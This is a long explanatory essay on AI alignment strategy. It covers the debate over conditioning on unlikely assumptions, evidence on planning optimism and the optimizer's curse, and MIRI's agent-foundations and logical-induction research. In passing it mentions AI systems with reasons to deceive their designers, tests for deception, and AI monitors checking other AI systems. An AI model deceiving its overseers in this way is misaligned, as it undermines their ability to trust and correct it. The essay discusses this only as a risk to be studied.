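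In the post, Yudkowsky answers someone who has a clever scheme and asks whether to act as if it will work, since everyone is dead otherwise. He says no. If humanity does survive, he expects it to be because his model of the problem was wrong in some surprising way that made the problem easier than he thought. He calls such an error a miracle. He thinks it probably won't be the one the schemer has bet on, and that the people able to use it will be those who kept working on the problem as it appeared to be.

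In terms of the formula, Yudkowsky is saying that D0 isn't zero. Some actions help even in worlds where the scheme's assumption fails, because they leave people better prepared for surprises. In the 2021 chat, for example, he says he would like to be able to run sizeable machine learning projects with trusted staff and keep the results unpublished. Building this ability is close to a robust strategy, since he thinks people would plausibly need it to make use of any miracle at all.

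He also objects that people don't stop at one assumption. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they say that if it's true they are doomed, so they may as well assume it isn't. They rarely count how often they have done this, and soon they are planning for a world that has almost no chance of being real. He allows that an expected-value argument might justify staking everything on an improbable assumption, but only once ever. The algebra shows that this limit is a rule of thumb and not a theorem, though it is a sensible one if other routes to survival exist.

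Excessive optimism about plans is another problem. Yudkowsky expects alignment to resemble rocket prototyping or computer security, where plans that look sound usually fail in practice. If a scheme seemed certain to work in theory, even to him, he would give it perhaps a 50% chance in practice. He would give a scheme that seemed 40% likely to work essentially no chance. He offers no data for these discounts, though a puzzle exercise has since tested this kind of optimism on a small scale. Such errors can still matter when a planner conditions on an assumption and stops using its probability, because if other routes exist, the best choice depends on whether the assumption's true probability is above the break-even point.

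Finally, he thinks desperate schemes usually do harm. Their inventors can answer every criticism by saying that we are doomed otherwise, so they have little reason to look for side effects. The schemes also take money and people away from other work.

Yudkowsky's case is weaker when acting on an assumption can make it more likely to hold, which is possible for the assumption that AI developers will cooperate but not for a mathematical conjecture. In a preface to the 2021 chat, he passes on a reminder from another researcher, Andrew Critch, that gloom about cooperation between developers can be self-fulfilling, because people who think cooperation is impossible won't try it.

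### Maximising the log odds

Yudkowsky measures dignity by the log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, p / (1 − p). With base-2 logarithms, each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity.

If the chance of survival is 0.1%, the odds are 1 to 999. A project that doubles those odds adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival, but ten such projects would bring the odds to about even if their effects multiply. Counting each doubling as one bit lets people see progress while the probability is still barely moving.

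When each action leads to a single known probability of survival, log odds and probability favour the same action, but they can disagree about gambles. A commenter on the post compared a flat 0.5% chance of survival with a coin toss between 0.1% and 1%. The coin toss is better, because it gives a 0.55% chance overall. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so somebody who maximised average log odds would choose the flat 0.5% and be less likely to survive, and might even avoid learning how bad things were.

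The reply in the comments was that log odds are a short-term guide and the long-term aim is still the probability of survival. A gambler who expects many more bets should refuse one with a 51% chance of doubling all their money and a 49% chance of losing it all, even though its expected return is positive. Similarly, a field that expects more opportunities shouldn't stake everything on the first. This is a good answer if those opportunities will come and small gains do multiply.

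Whether a planner measures progress in probability of survival or in bits also affects how much attention to give to hopeful possibilities. Suppose a planner is 90% sure that the chance of survival is 0.1% but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%. One extra bit, which doubles the odds of survival, adds 0.1 percentage points in the first case and nearly 17 in the second. After weighting each case by its likelihood, the hopeful case still accounts for about 19 times as much of the expected gain. A planner who maximises the probability of survival should therefore prepare mostly for the hopeful case, while one who counts bits values the two cases by their likelihood alone. So a planner can reasonably act as if things are better than they look, if the less hopeful case is kept in the calculation and turns out to contribute little.

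### Playing to one's outs

In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish, who works on risks from AI, accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is probably doomed, but thinks the talk of dying will discourage people. He takes his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will almost certainly lose. A good player looks for the cards that could still win the game, called outs, and plays so as to win if one of them comes up.

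This sounds like the reasoning that Yudkowsky attacked, and Ladish admits that people could take it that way. He tells them not to bet on one unlikely scheme, and says that playing to your outs may mean spending most of your time looking for outs. He also distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that must work for humanity to avoid extinction. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely to happen in time.

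The formula supports him here. Suppose survival requires three independent things, each 30% likely, so the chance of survival is 2.7%. A researcher who raises one of them to 40% raises the chance of survival to 3.6%. The work is useful only if the other two things go right, so the researcher can plan as if they will. This loses nothing, because nobody survives if either of them fails. With a comfortable improbability, by contrast, the researcher's own plan needs the assumption, but humanity might survive in some other way without it.

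It is often hard to tell which kind of assumption one has. For example, a reliable test for deception in AI systems might look necessary for survival, but it would matter much less if governments prevented anyone from building the dangerous systems. Showing that something is necessary requires ruling out every way to survive without it, including ways nobody has thought of.

The main objection from commenters on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* was that people, unlike Magic players, don't know what is in their deck. One wrote that people don't know all their outs and never will, and that what they take for an out may not be one. Another noted that one of the outs may simply be that the next few turns go better than expected, in which case ordinary good play is wiser than sacrificing everything for a particular card.

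As an invented example, suppose a planner knows of one route to survival, which has a 1% chance of success, and unknown routes have a combined 4% chance, with no overlap. A desperate measure doubles the known route's chance to 2% and halves the unknown routes' chance to 2%. The planner thinks the chance of survival has doubled, but it has dropped from 5% to 4%.

Ladish replied that he knew of no outs and was working on things that outs might require. He thought a shortage of people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. A commenter answered that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving alignment, so a few people with bad plans could outweigh many with good ones. Ladish called this a legitimate concern but said people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway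 in 1995. That isn't very reassuring, since the cult still killed more than a dozen people, and a competent, well-meaning person can also do damage by misjudging a plan.

### Long shots and convenient assumptions

In a separate discussion in 2022, a member of MIRI's staff applied the same concern to the choice of research projects. MIRI wanted more work that would probably fail but, if it succeeded, would help a great deal in the world MIRI expected. It saw too much work that was somewhat more likely to succeed but would help only if the problem turned out to be easier than expected. The staff member gave two examples of convenient assumptions behind such work: that an AI system's alignment will carry over to new situations as well as its abilities do, and that the first decisive AI systems will be safe by default. In principle some effort should go to both kinds of work, but from MIRI's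 perspective nearly the whole field was doing the second kind.

For a single project, expected value gives no general reason to prefer robust research to assumption-dependent research, or the reverse. Research with a 5% chance of success that helps in 90% of possible worlds has a 4.5% chance of helping, and so does research with a 45% chance of success that helps in 10% of them.

The two kinds of work differ when many teams are involved. If ten teams each try a different long shot of the first kind, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds and helps is about 36%. If ten teams do work of the second kind and all rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being true, the probability can't exceed 10%, however good their research is. This fits the staff member's hope that hundreds of people would try different approaches and that much of the field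 would then move to whichever did best. Assuming independence favors the long shots, though, since ten theories of alignment may all fail because of the same difficulty.

The distinction also depends on who is judging what is likely. A researcher who thinks alignment will probably carry over to new situations isn't assuming the difficulty away, and can say that MIRI is the one preparing for an unlikely case. MIRI's leaders thought their own institute's research was progressing too slowly, and MIRI later said it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research.

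### Karnofsky's higher estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, disagreed with Yudkowsky about the odds. In 2023 he argued that "success without dignity" was possible. Even if the groups worried about AI takeover barely grew in size or influence and made no surprising discoveries, he put the chance of avoiding a takeover above 10%.

In his account, developers first get lucky with systems of roughly human ability. Such systems learn much from human writing, so they may pick up a concept like "do what my supervisor is hoping for", and a little further training might make them act on it. Simple precautions might reduce some of the remaining risk. For example, developers could train some AI systems to find signs of danger in others, or they could attack their own systems to expose bad behaviour.

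The world would then have many safe AI workers before it had much more powerful systems. These workers might find a cheap alignment method that works for stronger AI. They might demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict monitoring, or become so good at fixing security flaws that people can contain dangerous systems. Karnofsky expects this to look messy up close, as most successful human projects do. He compares it to a mosquito net with holes, which may still keep the person under it from getting malaria.

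He considers three objections: that AI could go far beyond human level too quickly, that even human-level systems might need ambitious goals of their own, and that a few misaligned systems could defeat many aligned ones. He finds each plausible but less than 50% likely. His case, too, depends on several assumptions holding at once. If any one of these objections would defeat it, and they are independent and each just under 50% likely, the chance that all three are wrong is only a little above 12.5%. This is consistent with his "above 10%", but still low. He also thought it helped that the best models of the time had received very little reinforcement learning (training by reward), though he guessed that the situation would get worse. Developers have since come to rely on such training much more, so this part of his case is weaker now.

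Karnofsky can justify a plan without arguing that we may as well assume the best. If the plan's assumption is 30% or 40% likely, the plan can pass its break-even point even with the bad cases included, so a plan with no strong guarantee is a reasonable bet. Small improvements are also worth more at his odds than at Yudkowsky's. Doubling the odds from a 10% chance of survival adds about 8 percentage points, roughly 80 times as much as doubling them from 0.1%. He therefore sees value in many kinds of work, including communication with the public and regulators, while someone who thinks only a miracle can help may care mainly about buying time and finding brilliant theorists. He suspects that this second view suits people who would rather do theory, but this guess about motives has no bearing on the odds.

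### Logic, odds and motivation

Participants in the debate mostly agree about the logic of conditioning on an unlikely assumption. Yudkowsky grants that an expected-value argument could justify doing so, Ladish warns against adopting unlikely assumptions because they are comfortable, and Karnofsky relies on neither such an argument nor such assumptions. The only real dispute about the logic is over log odds, and the reply about repeated bets mostly resolves it.

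The main dispute is over probabilities. Whether to stake everything on one scheme depends on how its chance of success compares with the chances of the routes it would neglect or damage, rather than on the overall chance of survival. An extreme pessimist who gives the scheme a 0.01% chance and unknown routes 0.1% should reject it, and so should an optimist who gives them 5% and 50%. Someone who thinks the scheme accounts for nearly all of the chance of survival should accept it, whether that chance is large or small. The chance that an unknown route will work is about the hardest of these probabilities to estimate.

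The overall chance matters more for Karnofsky's question of whether imperfect plans and small improvements are worth much, and estimates of it differed even within MIRI. In a survey about a year before Yudkowsky's post, the five MIRI researchers who answered put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Three of them saw roughly a one in three chance of avoiding it, which is closer to Karnofsky's view than to Yudkowsky's, though five answers are too few to establish what MIRI as a whole believed.

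Ladish disagrees with Yudkowsky about mindset, not logic or odds, and says that their strategies are identical. He reports that a leading alignment researcher lost motivation after hearing repeatedly from Yudkowsky that every plan would fail, while Yudkowsky worries that people who need hope will deceive themselves to keep it. Both effects are plausible, but nobody in the debate measured either. Ladish was very confident only that the talk of dignity was bad for him, and much less sure what would work for other people.

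## Are planners' estimates of success too high? A puzzle exercise and the research behind it

People whose plans depend on an unlikely assumption may start to think it is likely and then overrate their chances, even though they could act on the assumption without believing it. Raymond Arnold (2024) watched this happen in a puzzle exercise, which he describes in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"*.

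### Nine predictions about a puzzle game

Arnold used Baba Is You, a computer game in which the rules of each level appear as blocks of words that the player can push. Players normally learn by moving things and seeing what happens, but Arnold's participants had to write a complete plan before making a move and aim to get it right the first time. They gave each step a probability. If a level contained something unfamiliar, they made two or three guesses about how it might work.

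Arnold first ran the exercise with three junior alignment researchers, one at a time. Two were new to the game and solved the first couple of levels without much difficulty. The third had played a little and started near where he had left off. Each then reached a level that looked impossible unless some questionable assumption about the game was true. They often said they wouldn't normally think the assumption likely, but they gave it about a 70% chance and went ahead. The assumption was false and the plan failed. Each researcher then tried two more assumptions, one after the other, and again gave each about a 70% chance, though one researcher lowered an estimate to 60% after a failure. All nine predictions were wrong.

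Arnold's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group of young people and got similar results, including a plan that somebody was 90% sure would work. He gives no count for that group.

He later tried the exercise on a mixture of younger and more experienced people in AI safety, several of them rather pessimistic, and thinks they did better overall. One wrote a correct plan at the first attempt. Another failed the level but had given a suitably low estimate of success. A third, whom Arnold calls Bob, gave each of his three attempts about a 50% chance, and all three failed. Accurate estimates of 50% would still produce three failures in a row about one time in eight, so Bob's may have been accurate. But although Bob had expected surprises, he was shaken by where they came from, and he ended up unsure whether long-term planning works at all.

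### What nine failures can show

If each of the first nine plans had a 70% chance of working and the results were independent, the chance of all nine failing would be 0.3 to the ninth power, or about 0.00002. The estimates were almost certainly too high for these people on these levels.

The size of the overestimate is much harder to determine. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of 28% would still produce nine failures about one time in twenty. But each person tried the same level three times, and may have misunderstood the same thing each time. If we count each person as a single observation, all three people would fail about as often even with a true rate of 63%. Arnold's results are therefore compatible with true rates both above and below the 20% break-even probability in the earlier example.

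The repeated attempts are less of an excuse for the participants themselves. When they made their second and third estimates, they knew the previous plan had failed and could have allowed for a deeper misunderstanding, but only one of them lowered their estimate. However, the count of nine leaves out the easy opening levels, which the two newcomers had planned successfully in the same way.

Arnold accepts that puzzles differ from research projects. Puzzle designers try to mislead players, and a level often contains parts that are easy to manipulate but don't help the player win. Still, he thinks a puzzle is mostly easier than real science, because it has a solution, a small world and a clear signal of success.

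The participants' reasoning is more sensible than it sounds, because each level has a solution. If a solution exists, and none is possible unless X is true, then X is true. Their mistake was to think they had ruled out every solution that didn't depend on X. Alignment researchers have no guarantee that a feasible solution exists, so in their case the same argument would have two doubtful premises instead of one. The exercise can't show whether they are more careful for that reason or less careful because more depends on the answer.

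If people reason badly about unfamiliar problems, perhaps we should distrust arguments for doom as well as plans for avoiding it. But the exercise doesn't support distrusting both equally, because the participants' errors weren't just random. All three overrated the assumption that their plan needed.

### People expect to finish sooner than they do

Psychologists have better evidence about a related error, the planning fallacy. People expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their honours theses, which were nearly finished. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. These averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer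 than 30% finished by the date they predicted. The students also gave a date assuming that everything went as badly as it possibly could, and only about half finished by then.

In a second study, 104 students named tasks they intended to finish within a week and said how sure they were of finishing by a particular time. For academic tasks, they were 74% sure on average but finished on time in 37% of cases. Students who knew the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest.

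In a third study, students thought aloud while making a prediction. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for how the work would go, 3% were about possible problems and 7% were about past experience. Students could remember being late before, but they tended to blame causes that were temporary and specific to that project, more than they did when explaining a friend's lateness.

Students who expected to take longer on their theses usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A planner who overrates every plan may therefore still be able to tell which plans are better. That is enough to rank several focused plans, but not to judge whether a plan's probability of success exceeds a fixed threshold such as 20%.

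Researchers have since found the same bias in many personal, academic and work-related tasks, according to *Backward planning*, a later study of planning methods. Finishing late is different from failing, but the difference is smaller in alignment, because a theory that arrives after the systems it concerns may be useless. The planning fallacy is therefore at least as much of a problem for foundational research as for shorter projects, and it is a reason to doubt any schedule for solving alignment, such as the four-year target OpenAI announced in 2023. A theoretical programme planned for ten years would take about sixteen if it overran in the same proportion as the students' theses, but nobody knows whether it would.

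### Chains of likely steps

A plan usually needs several things to go right, and people tend to overestimate the chance that all of them will. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. She found that people's estimates for the series stay too close to the probability of its individual steps.

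Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, report an experiment of this kind. People could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning that bet was only 48% (0.9 to the seventh power). People made the opposite mistake when one success was enough. Most preferred the simple 50% bet to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10% red, which had a 52% chance of winning.

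Tversky and Kahneman explain both mistakes by anchoring. People start from the probability of a single step, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust it enough. They warn that this makes people too optimistic about plans, which need every step to succeed, and leads them to underestimate the risk of failure in complex systems, which can break down if any one part fails. The choices show the direction of the error but not its size, because overrating the 48% bet by just over 2 points is enough to make someone prefer it.

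Knowing the individual steps better may not correct this overestimation. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, gave participants more experience with the component events. The participants' estimates for the combined events then followed the true probabilities more closely but were still too high. Similarly, an expert who knows each part of a research plan well could be good at ranking plans but too optimistic about all of them.

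### Choosing the best-looking plan

Planners can overrate the plan they choose even if their estimates are unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, because estimates contain errors and the highest is likely to be too high.

Suppose ten research plans each have a true 10% chance of success. A planner judges each one separately, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. (A few estimates will fall below zero, and a real planner would round these up, but that hardly affects the highest estimate.) The largest of ten such errors is about 1.54 standard deviations on average, so the best-looking plan gets an estimate of about 25%.

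This is above the break-even probability of 20%. A planner who looked at only one of these plans would rate it above 20% about 16% of the time, but the best-looking of the ten will be rated above 20% about 82% of the time. The planner will then choose it over foundational research, expecting about 2.5 points of risk reduction but getting 1, when foundational research would have given 2.

The curse is weaker if some options are better than others, but it doesn't vanish quickly. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice between three options. If all three have the same true value, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. If neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the simulated decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time. The original paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22 for that case, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports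 an error in the simulation and raises the figure to 0.54.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the value expected of a typical option. The less reliable the estimate, the further it moves. Suppose the planner knows that plans of this type succeed about 10% of the time, and that their true chances vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The estimate of 25% then drops to 13%. If the standard deviation is 10 points, it drops only to 17.5%. This correction requires the planner to know something about how plans generally turn out, which is hard to learn in a young field.

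An option can also look best because its estimate is vague. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* uses a model of a charity evaluator to show how an uncertain option can rank above better ones. Suppose that nine of the ten plans have errors of 5 points and one has errors of 20. All ten are still equally good, but the vague one will look best more than a third of the time. Foundational research has about the vaguest estimates of all, so the curse can also lead a planner to prefer theory.

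This may have affected Arnold's participants on a small scale, if they thought of several possible assumptions and kept the one that sounded best. But errors of 10 points would not turn a 10% chance into 70%, so selection alone probably doesn't explain their confidence.

### How careful estimates can be too low

Some people respond to this by splitting a plan into stages, estimating the probability of each and multiplying, but this method can go wrong too. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 2% chance of winning it, roughly the result of six stages at even odds. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy* uses Silver's article as an example of how the method can make almost anything look unlikely.

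Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can give too low an estimate for several reasons. The probability of each later stage should assume that the earlier ones succeeded, but people often judge it by what they knew at the start. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first looked. People also leave out other routes to the same result. And they favor middling probabilities, so the estimate falls with every stage they add. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from March 2016, when prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 75%. That implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Someone who had just read about overconfidence might have been unwilling to go as high as 90%.

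Suppose a plan has six stages and each is 95% likely to succeed if the earlier ones do. The plan then has a 74% chance of success. A cautious planner who estimates 80% for each stage gets 26%. If the break-even probability were 50%, this planner would reject a good plan, a false negative caused by caution.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains that the error can run the other way when any one of several events is enough to produce an outcome. Someone who lists ten independent routes to an outcome and gives each 10% gets a total of 65%. If the true figure for each route is 2%, the total is only 18%. The outcome could be survival or catastrophe, so both optimists and pessimists can make this mistake.

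Yudkowsky has warned about both errors. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes an experiment in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group gave a higher estimate for the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The two warnings are compatible because people tend to overestimate the probability of a detailed story when they judge it as a whole, but can easily underestimate it when they divide the story into many stages. A planner could try both methods and, if the answers are far apart, look for the reason.

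### Underrating AI progress while overrating one's own plan

AI forecasts are another reason not to treat optimism as a universal fault. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters about AI, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, don't measure everything people mean by progress, but this error is the opposite of the one Arnold's participants made.

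A person can easily make both errors. AI progress needs only one of many efforts to succeed, while a particular plan needs all its steps to succeed. If ten teams each have an independent 20% chance of reaching some milestone, the chance that at least one reaches it is 89%. If a safety plan has five independent steps, each 80% likely to succeed, the plan has a 33% chance of succeeding. Someone who anchors on the 20% and the 80% will underestimate the chance of the milestone and overestimate the chance of the plan, as people did with the marbles.

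People also judge their own work differently from other people's. In their fifth study, Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when other students would finish an assignment. The observers made more use of the students' past record than the students themselves did, and overestimated how long the students would take. For a safety researcher, AI progress is mostly other people's work, so the same researcher could underestimate how fast AI will progress and overestimate how fast their own project will.

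Nobody has tested either explanation on AI researchers, but if the two errors occur together, their effects add up. Suppose a theorist expects to finish in eight years and expects dangerous systems in ten. If the theory takes thirteen years, as it would if it overran like the students' theses, and the systems arrive in seven, the theory will be six years late instead of two years early. A planner who corrects only one of the estimates will still be too late.

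### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A common remedy is to use a reference class, which means asking how similar projects turned out. Buehler and colleagues tested a version of this in their fourth study. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour, with a deadline of one or two weeks. Some students first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished. Others also worked out what finish date this implied for the new assignment and described how they might come to finish it then.

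| | No prompt | Recalled past work | Linked it to the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished on time | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Average size of error, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Remembering the past did little to improve predictions. Linking it to the new task removed the average bias, but the predictions were no more accurate, because some were now too late instead of too early. The optimizer's curse comes from the size of the errors, even without bias, so a field that removed its bias in this way would still overrate the plans it picked.

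The essay *Planning Fallacy* goes further and tells planners to ignore everything special about their project and base their estimate only on how long similar ones took. The students in the 1994 experiment remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, and predicting the same for the new assignment would have been much too pessimistic. For alignment, it is also unclear which projects are similar. Nobody has aligned a system far more capable than people, so a planner has to choose between classes such as scientific theories, security systems and earlier alignment proposals, which may have very different success rates.

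Recording predictions and checking them helps when results come quickly. Weather forecasters, who give a chance of rain every day and learn the outcome the next day, are well known for their good calibration. Rewarding good calibration is not enough by itself. Tversky and Kahneman report that when people gave ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time, the ranges missed it about 30% of the time, and that scoring rules that rewarded good calibration did not remove the problem.

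What people learn from feedback on one kind of question may also not transfer to other kinds. Arnold became good at a calibration game within a couple of hours, but found the skill didn't carry over very well to questions he cared about. He expects experienced researchers to become decent at predicting which directions will work in their own field, but doubts that this skill is reliable without deliberate practice or that it transfers to a field they haven't mastered.

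Feedback can also mislead. On a physics puzzle, Arnold tried several approaches, built models and felt he was making good progress, then got the wrong answer. He worries that alignment researchers who experiment on current models get plenty of feedback that may not apply to much more powerful systems, while theorists may get almost none.

Arnold's other suggestions are his best guesses, and he says he can't yet point to a result that shows they help. He is more hopeful about researchers who have worked on several kinds of problem and learn from mentors with different views. He also wants people to list their basic assumptions, ask what they would do if these were wrong, and think through everything that has to go right for their research to matter. The last exercise is a sensible way to find neglected steps, but someone who then multiplies cautious guesses for every step may commit the multiple-stage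 fallacy.

Forecasts by alignment researchers about their own projects would be much better evidence than a puzzle game. Arnold suspects that most researchers never put their research plans into a form they could bet on. A useful record would not have to be very large. If researchers made 20 independent, well-calibrated forecasts at 70% each, the chance of ten or fewer coming true would be only about 5%. If each forecast actually had a 40% chance of coming true, that figure would be about 87%.

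## Theoretical research at MIRI and the Alignment Research Center

MIRI and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have both tried to develop theory that doesn't depend on disputed claims about AI. MIRI wanted results that would hold for any design of advanced AI. ARC assumes the design will be close to today's machine learning, but tries to avoid optimistic assumptions about what training will produce.

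### Why MIRI chose agent foundations

MIRI was founded in 2000 to speed up AI development. Its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 its main research was agent foundations, a choice explained in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014).

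MIRI's researchers looked for problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that mattered for alignment in particular. They also wanted problems that would be unsafe to leave to AI systems. For example, a system with reasons to deceive its designers can't be trusted to work out how to build systems without such reasons. They expected solutions to help with almost any sufficiently advanced system, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred.

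Soares and Fallenstein argue for theoretical research by pointing to the limits of testing. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Its design used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have revealed this solution, and a system cleverer than its designers could find much stranger ones. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted to understand why a system should behave well outside the tests, which first requires an exact statement of the problem it is meant to solve.

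MIRI wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to list every possible continuation as a branching tree and work backwards from the ends. No computer can build the whole tree, but without this ideal solution it would be hard to explain why a practical shortcut should work.

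One open problem is in decision theory. Suppose a program plays a one-off game against an exact copy of itself. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and so leads to betrayal, although the copy is certain to make the same move. A better theory would have to define what would happen if a program did something it does not in fact do. It would also have to cover opponents that are only similar, such as a program that makes the same choice 98% of the time.

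Soares and Fallenstein admitted that the work might prove irrelevant, but they thought not preparing was much riskier. They were writing when superintelligence seemed likely to be decades away.

### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result concerns another problem on the agenda, how to be uncertain about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as likely as any statement it follows from. An ideal reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation.

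Real reasoners often know a program's code without knowing its output, because they haven't had time to run it. Garrabrant and colleagues developed a standard for good beliefs in that situation by treating probabilities as prices.

Imagine a market in mathematical claims. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell shares at a price equal to its current probability. Every day a theorem prover adds some newly proved statements to a list, and the reasoner sets new prices. Traders look for mistakes in the prices. A trader exploits the reasoner if the possible value of the trader's holdings grows without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can exploit it. ("Reasonably fast" means that the time needed to compute the trades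 for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.)

Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 6 cents for digits too far along to calculate. A trader buys one share for each of 100 digits and pays $6. About ten of the digits will be sevens, so the shares return about $10. The trader can repeat this forever, limiting its losses by never holding too many unsettled shares at once. No trader can exploit a logical inductor this way, so its price must approach 10 cents. The same argument applies to any pattern that a fast program can find, including patterns that nobody has proved.

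A second trader shows why a logical inductor never becomes certain that a claim is false unless the claim can be disproved. The trader buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It spends less than $1 in total, but if the price goes to zero, the number of shares it owns grows without limit. As long as nobody can disprove the claim, those shares might pay out, so the trader has exploited the reasoner.

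In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that people had wanted from a reasoner that is not logically omniscient, including good calibration. They designed their standard around two of these properties: a computer can carry out the method, and fast traders cannot exploit it. The other ten properties follow from that standard.

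They also proved that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing collection of traders into a single trader with a limited budget, then searches for prices at which that trader can make almost no profit however the claims turn out. Such prices always exist because the rules require traders to change their trades smoothly as prices change, without jumping suddenly from buying to selling.

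The result shows that a computable reasoner can have all these properties at once, but it guarantees very little about how good the reasoner's beliefs are on any particular day. If someone replaced a logical inductor's first million days of prices with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor, because the definition only constrains long-run behaviour. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently, and it includes no method for choosing what to think about or what to do. The problem of the program and its copy therefore remains open.

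### Dewey's doubts and MIRI's answer

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his doubts about this kind of research. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that a design mistake in advanced AI could be catastrophic. But he gave only about a 20% chance that MIRI's theory would significantly help developers build aligned systems, assuming it reached maturity and few people did other alignment research. He lowered this to 10% after allowing for the other research.

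He mainly doubted that the research would transfer to real AI systems. He could find no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in one. The nearest example was AIXI, a formula for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but this was a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for. He thought transfer especially unlikely if advanced AI arrived soon, since it would then probably resemble the machine learning of the day.

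Dewey also gave weight to the views of other experts. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's own advisers had reviewed five of MIRI's papers for the organization, and their reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. He acknowledged that such judgments might deserve less weight, since few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, which he thought was a significant advance in philosophy.

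Nate Soares replied for MIRI that the aim was to understand AI well enough to prevent many kinds of failure, not to prevent a particular failure with each theorem. He argued that any system that reasons about the physical world has to deal with facts it hasn't had time to work out, so designers should understand how it does so. He compared early design choices in AI to a 1970s decision by the designers of the programming language C to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length, which was still causing security flaws decades later. He cited Shannon, Turing and Bayes as precedents for useful theory.

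These precedents are weaker evidence than they look, because people remember the theories that proved useful and forget the rest. Dewey's search for precedents avoids some of this problem by starting with theories close to MIRI's. But he also compared MIRI's programme with a vaguer alternative, training AI to reason in ways that people approve of. One commenter worried that the alternative only looked better because fewer people had examined it, which would be another case of the optimizer's curse.

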